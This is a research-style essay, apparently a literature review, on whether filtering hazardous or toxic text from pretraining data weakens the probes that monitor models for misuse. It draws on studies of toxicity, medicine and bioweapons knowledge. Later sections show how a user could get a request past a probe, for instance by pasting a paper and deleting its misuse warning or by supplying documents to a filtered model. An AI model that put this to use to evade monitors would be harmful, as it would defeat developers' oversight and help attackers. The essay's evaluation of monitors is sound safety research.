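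The drop differed greatly between tests, which the average doesn't show. The strictest filter reduced performance by 0.9 points on ToxiGen, but by 8.6 on the fourth round of DynaHate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, recall at a false positive rate of 1% would fall from about 34% to 31% on ToxiGen. On DynaHate it would fall from about 18% to 9%, so the monitor would catch about half as many hateful texts.

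The losses at thresholds above 0.3 are less certain. In a separate comparison of quality filters, the same paper reports an AUROC for the unfiltered C4 model of 93.1 instead of 91.2 on Social Bias Frames, and 87.4 instead of 89.0 on the third round of DynaHate. Scores for what should be the same model therefore differ by up to 1.9 points, about as much as most of these losses. The drop on DynaHate at 0.3 is too large to explain this way.

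Removing 39% of a corpus might also harm a model by leaving less varied text, but the amount removed can't be the whole explanation. The strictest quality filter removed 54% of C4, yet toxicity recognition improved by 1.8%. Some of the loss in toxicity recognition may still reflect a generally weaker model, because the strictest toxicity filter also lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%.

Few developers filter this heavily. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most use simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or pages with explicit profanity. Longpre and colleagues tested one such rule, which dropped every document containing a word from a list of obscenities. It removed 21% of C4 and lowered toxicity recognition by 1.8%.

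Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned these classifiers and did not fit any probes. Fine-tuning can build features that pretraining left out, yet the losses remained even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on toxicity data. Fitting a probe cannot build such features, so a refitted probe would probably lose at least as much.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

After their toy experiment on entanglement, Li and colleagues fit probes to versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained these versions on mixtures of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people can post. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models with different random seeds at each step.

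Every model trained on the same amount of C4, so models with more toxic text did not have less clean text. This removes one ambiguity in the earlier study but creates another, because the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The model with the most 4chan text therefore trained on 28% more text overall. Li and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of training tokens on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but report no such comparison for the probes.

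Li and colleagues placed the probes on attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way. They describe their model as having 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in total. For each head, they took the output at the last token of each of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They fitted a linear probe on four fifths of the texts and measured its accuracy on the remaining 1,792.

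This comparison covers only the two extremes, 0% and 25%. Mean accuracy across heads was higher in the model trained with 4chan (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). The paper gives no unit, but the difference must be in percentage points, since accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. At the middle of the interval, an average probe would classify about 17 more of the 1,792 texts correctly. The paper also doesn't name the statistical test, so it is unclear whether the interval accounts for differences between training runs or only between heads.

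The model trained with 4chan data also had more heads with very high accuracy. Li and colleagues consider this more important than mean accuracy, because their method for reducing toxicity acts only on the most accurate heads.

As a second check, Li and colleagues fitted new probes to the residual stream, using comments from Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset. A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which is used to calculate how likely that token is to come next. The team listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to the direction of the best probe. About 6 were toxic for the model trained only on C4, and about 11 for the model trained with 4chan. This is weak evidence, because a gap of five in 50 could easily arise by chance. The count also depends partly on judgement, since both lists include names of identity groups that are insults only in some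 contexts.

### What would the gain mean for a monitor?

The average gain of 0.9 percentage points is small, but it includes heads that may have nothing to do with toxicity. Every head could have improved by 0.9 points, or a tenth of the heads could have improved by about 9 points while the rest stayed the same. A developer would prefer the second case, because a monitor can read the best heads and ignore the others. The larger group of accurate heads suggests something closer to the second case, though the paper doesn't report how much the best heads improved.

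Even a large improvement in some heads might not help a monitor much. If heads share the model's width of 1,024 equally, each of these probes reads 64 numbers, whereas most monitoring probes read the whole residual stream. More toxicity heads may only repeat the same information if the clean model already has a few good ones. But if the new heads detect texts that the old ones missed, a probe on the full activation could improve by more than any single head. Li and colleagues report the nearest tokens for their residual-stream probes but not the probes' accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how much a monitor would improve.

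ToxiGen may also be an insensitive test. Filtering reduced the AUROC of Longpre and colleagues' classifiers least on ToxiGen, by 0.9 points, which is about the size of the gain in probe accuracy here. If DynaHate is more sensitive for probes, as it was for those classifiers, the two Olmo models might differ more on it. Accuracy at a single default threshold is also a poor guide to recall at a low false positive rate.

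Several features of the design make it hard to apply the result to filtering:

- The researchers added toxic text instead of removing it, and even the smallest addition was 5%. A filter normally removes toxic text that makes up a small share of a corpus and is scattered across many kinds of document.
- The clean model had probably read some toxic text as well. C4's developers removed pages with listed obscenities, but people can write insults without using any of those words. A stricter filter could therefore leave a weaker feature than the one in the 0% model.
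- All the added text came from one forum, and the dataset consists of posts from its "Politically Incorrect" board. Posts that attack ethnic and religious groups resemble the subject of ToxiGen, so the gain may be smaller for threats or sexual content.
- Forum posts also differ from most web pages in style. No model in the experiment trained on an equal amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with slang and short messages.

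O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works differently for scientific knowledge, which is a reason not to extend this result from toxic language to probes for weapons. For toxicity, the experiment is good evidence that the training mixture affects what a linear probe can detect, but poor evidence of how many more attacks would get past a monitor on a filtered model.

### Detecting toxicity and steering away from it

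Li and colleagues mainly wanted to make models less toxic. They used inference-time intervention, a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it generates text. They chose 30 attention heads with accurate probes and pushed each head's output away from the toxic direction at every step. They scored the toxicity of the generated text from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, and measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much the intervention damaged the model.

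| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its loss on ordinary text was much lower. This effect is far larger than the difference in probe accuracy, and the paper's title, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, refers to it.

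The best training mixture for steering was not the best one for detection, so the steering results shouldn't be read as evidence about monitoring. When the researchers asked the models directly whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, performance kept improving up to 25% 4chan data. Steering worked best at 10% and then got worse, although it still worked better than on the clean model. The probe comparison used the 25% model, while the table above uses the 10% model, so the paper doesn't directly show that more accurate probes made steering easier.

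Overlap between features also affects steering and monitoring differently. Steering along a direction that toxicity shares with innocent features changes those features too, which damages ordinary text. A fitted probe can avoid the shared direction and lose only some of its signal, so a model could be hard to steer but still easy to monitor. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that generate proteins, where linear probes could recognise toxins but being able to detect a property does not guarantee being able to control it.

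Some of the benefit also appeared with ordinary safety training. Li and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. After DPO, the clean model had a toxicity score of 38.9 on ToxiGen prompts, compared with 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data. The difference was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6 respectively.

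They also tested the models' resistance to an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained on 10% 4chan data. The difference is 15 requests, which could be chance. The test also measured steering as a defence, so the attack did not have to get past a probe.

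### Where in the model is toxicity easiest to read?

Researchers comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one have to choose which layers to probe. In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied more than 20 existing models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They gave the models about 22,000 prompts and averaged each layer's activations over all tokens. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each prompt's Perspective score, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

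In six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Results also became less stable, with a standard deviation across repeated probes of 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23. A study that probed only a late layer could therefore underestimate how much a model represents about toxicity.

The toxic direction also changes between layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that the weights of probes fitted at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B pointed in substantially different directions, though they were more alike near the output. If filtering moved the clearest toxicity signal from layer 10 to layer 14, someone comparing the two models only at layer 10 would mistake the move for a loss. Fitting a separate probe at every layer of both models avoids this error.

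Waldis and colleagues also separated kinds of toxicity by how much they depend on single words. For each prompt they calculated

word sensitivity = score of the most toxic single word − score of the whole prompt

The average was positive for profanity and sexually explicit text, which can often be recognized from one word. It was around zero or below for insults, threats and attacks on identity groups, which depend more on context. The models' activations contained less information about these kinds. Filtering may widen this gap, because a filtered corpus still contains many toxic words in harmless sentences but fewer examples of ordinary words used to threaten someone. A test made up mostly of profanity could then show little damage from filtering even if the model had become much worse at representing threats.

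Word cues can also make a probe score well before the model has learned much. Maruyama and Pace followed a harm direction through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. Their results need caution because the write-up has not been peer reviewed, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with a language model. The AUROC was about 0.9 even close to random initialisation. When they reworded the test prompts but kept the meaning, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints, then rose gradually during training. Probes on a filtered and an unfiltered model could therefore score equally well on the original prompts by relying on word cues, and differ only on the reworded ones.

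Waldis and colleagues report that information about toxicity appears early in pretraining, and that models that encode more of it generally produce less toxic text. Their evidence for the second finding is both correlational and causal. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan to Olmo-1B's training data improved toxicity detection but also made the unsteered model more toxic. Both results can hold, because existing models differ in many ways besides how well they represent toxicity, whereas Li and colleagues changed only the training mixture. Exposure to toxic text can teach a model both to recognise toxicity and to imitate it, and later training or steering can suppress the imitation.

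Training after pretraining may also weaken a probe. In one of Waldis and colleagues' case studies, using DPO to make a model less toxic removed a significant part of the toxicity information from its activations. An unfiltered model could therefore lose some of this information after pretraining, and a developer who tests probes only on the base model would miss the change. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would have to give the filtered and unfiltered models the same later training and then refit the probes.

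## Can a model trained without a hazardous subject still recognise it?

For a technical subject, the most direct evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with and without medical text. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, fitting new probes to every model. The probes recognised medical text almost as well in the filtered models, but they were much worse at distinguishing branches of medicine when the filter worked token by token. Two other projects removed text related to weapons and measured the models' remaining knowledge, but neither reports whether the models could still recognise the subject.

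### Removing medicine from the training data

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine covers clinical care, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. They wanted the models to keep general biology. They trained the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Even the largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web pages for its removal to have a visible effect.

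To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret, and they kept the 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated at least one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

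Suppose a document contains the sentence "After lunch the nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", and the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical. Rathi and Radford compared three ways of filtering:

- **Document filtering** keeps or drops the whole document. If this is the only medical sentence in a memoir, the document probably stays and the model trains on all of it.
- **Loss masking** keeps the sentence but ignores the model's errors on the three marked words. The model still reads those words when it predicts "and drove home".
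- **Token removal** also ignores errors on the marked words, and replaces them with a placeholder so that the model never reads them.

Both token methods use the training loss

loss = sum over t of m_t × (−log p_t)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position t, and m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. With loss masking, medical words still influence the predictions of later words, so training can give the model some representation of them. Token removal prevents this, except where the classifier misses a word.

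Document filtering leaves much more medical text in the corpus. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. At least 19% of all documents therefore stayed in the corpus even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical.

The models' medical knowledge differed accordingly. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models' answers about how adults get botulism show the same pattern. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also named food, but gave the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media", and the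 one trained with token removal described it as a result of cell division.

### Separating medical from non-medical text

Rathi and Radford then trained linear probes on different layers of each model to classify single tokens as medical or non-medical. The training data was about two million labelled tokens from web pages, books, and papers in medicine, biology, chemistry, philosophy and other fields. To do well, a probe therefore had to separate medicine from related sciences that the filter had kept, not just scientific writing from everyday prose.

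The small gap in recognition between filtered and unfiltered models was largest for small models trained with token filtering, and it closed as the models grew. Over the same range of sizes, the gap in medical knowledge widened as filtering became more effective at removing it.

The closing gap fits the idea that features compete for space in a model's activations, which each held 448 numbers in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest. But the larger models also had more layers and were trained on more text, so the extra space may not be the reason.

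The probes' labels came from Gemma 2 9B, which had not gone through this filtering. A developer refitting a probe on a filtered model likewise needs labels from people or from another model trained on the subject.

### Separating one medical field from another

Rathi and Radford also tested the probes with papers on neurology and on infectious disease from medRxiv, an online archive of medical research. Probes on all the models were about equally good at telling either field from non-medical text. But probes on the token-filtered models were substantially less accurate at telling the two fields apart than those on the unfiltered model. Probes on the document-filtered model did better than those on the token-filtered ones.

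One likely reason is that a linear probe on a model this small has only 448 weights, too few to memorise the vocabulary of two medical fields. The probe therefore depends on the model already representing words such as "seizure" and "cortex" near each other and away from words such as "sepsis". A model learns such groupings by predicting text that contains the words, and token filtering prevents this. The passages that document filtering leaves in may be enough to teach some of the groupings, just as the document-filtered model still connected botulism with food.

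The test covered only models with 61 million parameters. The gap on medical and non-medical text closed with scale, so the gap between medical fields might close too, but Rathi and Radford report no larger models for this comparison. They also describe the classified items as tokens in one place and documents in another, which matters because a whole document gives a probe much more information than a single token.

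### Evidence from refusal training

Rathi and Radford suggest that the models detect unfamiliar tokens. This would explain both probe results, because unfamiliarity distinguishes medical words from other words but not from each other.

Rathi and Radford found some support for this when they trained the largest models to refuse medical questions. They trained chat versions of the models on common health questions paired with one-sentence refusals, and on general instructions paired with normal answers. They then tested each model on new questions of both kinds.

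| Training data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more than for general instructions | Nearly as many as for health questions |

Token removal gave the best results, and it should create the sharpest boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words. Document filtering should blur that boundary because many of the documents it keeps still contain medical passages, and its results were the worst. Loss masking is in between, since the model processes medical words but isn't trained to predict them.

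However, refusal rates depend on more than recognition. A model that doesn't know the answers to health questions may be easier to train to refuse them. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few general instructions, so it could evidently tell health questions from general instructions better than the first experiment suggested.

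A more direct test would be to run the probe on harmless text about another subject missing from the training data. If the probe detects unfamiliarity, it should wrongly flag that text as medical. Rathi and Radford report no such test.

### Does extra medical text improve a probe?

While building their filter, Rathi and Radford compared several models as the basis for a token classifier. They froze each model and fitted a linear probe to its activations. In the most relevant comparison, one model trained only on educational web pages, while for another, papers from the medical archive PubMed made up half of the training tokens. They measured the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are medical:

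F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each model in the table is a pair of networks, one reading forwards and one backwards.

| Size of each network | Pretraining text | F1 on validation data | F1 on test web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | Web pages | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| 61 million | Half medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| 113 million | Half medical papers | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| 224 million | Half medical papers | 0.856 | 0.894 |

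The medical papers raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the other score by 0.003. Using larger networks helped more. Rathi and Radford count the validation gain as an improvement and conclude that pretraining on a subject makes that subject easier to classify, but these two rows give little support for that conclusion.

The comparison also doesn't test filtering, because neither corpus was filtered and the educational web pages already contained a good deal of medicine. It shows only that once a model has been trained on that much text about a subject, training it on more does little to improve a probe for that subject. A model trained on almost no such text could still do worse, as the smallest token-filtered models did.

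### Removing text related to weapons

*Deep Ignorance* describes a similar experiment with larger models and a subject closer to real misuse. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were used for annealing, a final stage with more scientific text and practice questions.

The filter started with a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers related to biological threats. The simplest version dropped the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of the terms. A more selective version passed those documents to a small text classifier, which could return them to the corpus. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

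O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model scored each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would give 25% on either version. The last column shows MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

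| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Without options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Term list | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when they could not see the answer options. They scored above chance when they could, perhaps because they had learned general strategies for multiple-choice tests.

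O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of papers on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* reports that these models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. By contrast, models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on dangerous text, recovered the knowledge quickly. The filtered models' slow recovery suggests that they lacked the knowledge rather than failing to use it, but it doesn't show whether a probe could still detect the subject.

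At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they report this as a relative reduction of one third:

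(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, but it kept two thirds of its above-chance performance on the weapons questions. A filter that leaves so much weapons knowledge intact would probably damage a probe less than one that brings a model close to chance on those questions.

Chen and colleagues report that several classifiers detected weapons content, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. They tested these classifiers as candidates for the filter, and did not measure whether the filtered model's own activations could reveal the same content. The high scores were also a poor guide to how well filtering would work. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on their synthetic test documents, but when they added a prompted classifier as a second check, filtering no longer lowered the model's score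 on weapons questions. They suggest that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, a risk that also applies to probes tested only on generated examples.

### Knowledge and propensities

The weapons results seem to conflict with the toxicity studies, in which filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and harder to steer away from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile them by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A model can learn a precise fact, such as how a virus spreads between mammals, only from the few documents that contain it. Propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, don't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. Filtering should therefore be able to remove knowledge, but a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

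O'Brien and colleagues offer this as speculation. They partially support it with tests on models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content in general. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples could still draw harmful answers from them.

An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that removing the 10% of training documents that various methods identified as most responsible for a model saying "Your feelings are valid" did not make it say this any less often. This was despite fewer than 0.2% of the documents containing "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern". The result fits the idea that propensities come from many sources. However, the documents were apparently from the data that turns a base model into an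 assistant, and such fine-tuning data may behave differently from pretraining data.

The hypothesis doesn't directly predict what happens to a probe, because recognising misuse is neither a fact nor a propensity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is more useful here because it depends on whether the filter makes the vocabulary unfamiliar, which happens with a technical subject but not with toxic language. A request for help with a weapon can contain both technical terms and signs of an intention to hurt people. The technical terms may be unfamiliar to the model, but the signs of intention are ordinary words it has seen in many other contexts.

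### What might survive for a misuse monitor

The medical experiments suggest that a probe on a filtered model could still flag exchanges about the missing subject, but might struggle to separate dangerous from legitimate work within it. No study described here tested this with misuse requests. If the same is true of misuse requests, the probe could still serve as a first-stage filter but would be less suited to deciding which users to block.

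How well a probe can still tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones probably depends on what the filter removes besides dangerous methods. If it keeps ordinary virology, dangerous requests will contain more unfamiliar material than legitimate ones, and a probe could use that difference. Rathi and Radford's probes did something similar when they separated medicine from the biology that the filter had kept.

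A broader filter also removes legitimate work. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list flagged 98% of the documents related to biological threats, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were related to them. Legitimate and dangerous requests might look equally unfamiliar to a model trained on data filtered this way.

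The effect also depends on the type of filter. In the medical experiments, document filtering did less damage than token filtering to the distinction between neurology and infectious disease. Both weapons projects removed whole documents, so the worst medical result may overstate the problem for models filtered by their methods.

There are also several reasons to doubt that the good results would carry over to a real monitor:

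- Neurology and infectious disease differ in subject, while dangerous and legitimate virology can share nearly all their vocabulary. The second distinction may be harder for any model, filtered or not.
- The probes classified single tokens. A monitor can combine evidence from a whole request, which should help, but an attacker can also choose words that carry little evidence.
- The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies deploy. The trend with size is encouraging for recognising a subject, but nobody has measured it for distinctions within one.
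- Nobody measured recall at a low false positive rate. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.83, tested on equal numbers of medical and non-medical tokens, catches 83 of every 100 medical tokens and wrongly flags 17 of every 100 others, far more than the 0.1% of ordinary conversations that Anthropic's threshold allows.

### The comparison that is still missing

A limited literature search found no study that compares the recall of misuse probes fitted to matched models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports the closest result, from a linear probe on Evo2-7B, a DNA model trained on filtered data. The probe predicted virulence, measured by the dose that kills half of the test animals, and performed 77% better than a probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

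Virulence varies among pathogens, so this probe detected more than the general subject. This is some evidence that filtering doesn't destroy all finer distinctions. But Llama is a poor comparison because it is a language model, not a model of DNA. Without an unfiltered version of Evo2-7B, the result can't show how much filtering weakened the probe.

The models released with *Deep Ignorance* would allow a proper test on language. They include an unfiltered model and several filtered ones, the most lightly filtered of which had only about 1% of its pretraining documents removed. Researchers could fit probes to each model with the same labelled requests, then check whether the probes' recall falls gradually or suddenly as the filter becomes stricter. The harmless examples would have to include legitimate questions about virology. The researchers should also leave out the versions with circuit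 breaking, which disrupts the activations that a probe reads.

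## Does a weaker probe matter if the filtered model lacks the knowledge?

Even if filtering weakens misuse probes, the loss might do little harm. A filter removes text that could teach a model both to recognise a hazard and to help someone create it. A model that can't tell a dangerous laboratory method from a routine one usually can't explain the dangerous method either. Most requests that the probe misses would then be ones the model can't usefully answer. We can call this the coincidence argument, because it depends on the model lacking both abilities at once.

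EleutherAI, the research group that led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, starts from a similar intuition. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses. A simple estimate shows why this could outweigh a weaker probe:

harmful requests that get useful help = harmful requests × (1 − recall) × chance that an answer is useful

A filtered model can be safer overall even if its probe is much worse. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 harmful requests reach an unfiltered model whose probe has a recall of 90%, and that half of the 100 unflagged requests get a useful answer. That makes 50 useful answers. If filtering lowers recall to 60% but also lowers the chance of a useful answer to 2%, 400 requests go unflagged and only eight of them get a useful answer.

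Filtering also has an advantage over monitoring, because disguising a request can hide it from a probe but can't give the model facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted both prompts with 16 sample questions and answers and automatically optimised attack text, especially on questions without answer options.

Still, the two losses need not occur together. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could recognise medical text without knowing much medicine, which is harmless for oversight. In Merullo and colleagues' constellation example, by contrast, the model had knowledge that a linear map captured poorly. The table shows the four combinations, where "feature" means whatever a refitted probe needs to recognise the hazard.

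| Ability to help | Feature | Likely example | Consequence for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | An unfiltered model | The probe can work as a first filter, and the developer needs one. |
| Absent | Present | Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for medicine in general | The probe works, but mostly flags requests the model can't answer well. |
| Absent | Absent | A thoroughly filtered model answering from memory | Missed requests do little direct harm, but the developer doesn't learn who is trying. |
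| Present | Absent | Possibly a filtered model that receives the missing facts in a document | Harmful requests get useful answers, and a second stage behind the probe never sees them. |

The coincidence argument applies only to the third row. Even there, losing the warning matters, because a user who fails once may return with better material or try another company's model.

### When the user or a search tool supplies the facts

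O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use information they had never learned. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers on the removed subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it (open-book).

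The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. *Deep Ignorance* shows the scores in a bar chart without exact values. EleutherAI's account of the paper suggests that the small gap may exist because the best answers combine what a model has learned with what it reads.

The test made retrieval as easy as possible, since each prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading. It also gives little evidence of how much an attacker would gain, because anyone holding the abstract could have answered the question without a model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use directly. The result shows that filtered models can read about the missing subject. The experiment didn't test whether they could combine fifty papers into a workable plan, which would save a person far more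 effort.

Documents could still reverse the earlier estimate. Suppose that a relevant document raises the filtered model's chance of giving a useful answer from 2% to 40%. If about 28% of harmful requests include such a document, the filtered model helps as many attackers as the unfiltered one. An attacker who knows about the filtering has a reason to include one.

The document might also help the probe, because the model's activations now contain information from it. When He and colleagues taught a model to read ciphers, probes that had failed on the disguised prompts began to work. But answering a question and recognising a danger can require different facts. For example, an abstract may state which change made an experiment succeed without mentioning that the change is dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* includes no probes, so it can't show whether the feature returns with the ability.

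Circuit breaking prevented filtered models from answering the open-book questions, but it aims to erase the linearly encoded information that a linear probe relies on. A developer would have to test whether a new probe could learn to detect the resulting scrambling instead. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on the removed subject and then supplied the abstract.

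### A pasted document, step by step

A user might paste a ten-page research paper into a filtered model, ask it to turn the methods section into a checklist, and then ask why one step keeps failing. Neither the paper nor the user mentions weapons, but a specialist would recognise the technique as dangerous.

Suppose that the probe combines three features, each between 0 and 1, and flags positive scores:

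raw score = 2 × (technical subject) + 3 × (dangerous technique) + 3 × (stated harmful purpose) − 4

In an unfiltered model, the first two features are 1 and the third is 0, so the score is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the probe flags the request. The filtered model's training data contained nothing that connects the technique with danger, so its second feature stays at 0, the score is 2 − 4 = −2, and the request passes. A student's question about a routine paper in the same field also scores −2, so no threshold can separate the two.

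If the paper's introduction warns about misuse, the model can pick up the danger from the text. A value of 0.8 for the second feature would give 2 + 2.4 − 4 = 0.4, enough for a flag. But the user can delete the introduction before pasting the paper.

The filtered model can still write the checklist, because that takes only reading and rewriting. Explaining the failed step may take knowledge that isn't in the paper, in which case the model would probably guess. The coincidence argument therefore still applies to the troubleshooting, but not to the checklist.

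A company that hosts its own model can control some of this material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to databases of dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses, only for trusted users. This would limit what the company's tools supply, but users could still paste such material into their prompts.

### When later training restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues restored some of the knowledge with little computation. Their fine-tuning on papers about the removed subject used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. Acquiring the knowledge therefore seems to require relevant documents. EleutherAI hopes this requirement will stop people who lack good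 data, but doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on such data.

For this route, the quality of the probe matters only if someone other than the user controls the model. A person who downloads an open model can run it without any monitor, so a better probe wouldn't help. It could help with a hosted model, whose developer may add scientific text in a later stage of training or let customers fine-tune the model on their own documents.

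Training a filtered model on the text that was removed may create the missing feature as well as the ability. A probe fitted before that training has no weight on the new feature, so the model could become capable while the old probe still fails to detect the feature. Refitting the probe might solve this. It is safest to assume that any training on the removed subject makes earlier probe results out of date.

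### When the ability comes from general skill

A model can also acquire a dangerous ability without much training aimed at it. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 nevertheless came close to Mythos 5, a model restricted to trusted partners, at finding vulnerabilities, though it remained well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general capability.

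Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives the results with the safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for unknown flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes and tries to write a working exploit.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
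| Complete OSS-Fuzz exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits in ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The comparison between the two Opus models is the most informative, because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both. Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as the other model and produced six times as many complete Firefox exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, rated an early version of Opus 5 as similar to Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks. That version completed one simulation in 8 of 10 attempts, although the networks had no active defenders. Anthropic reported in September that its strongest model, Mythos 5.1, still substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's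 cyber tests.

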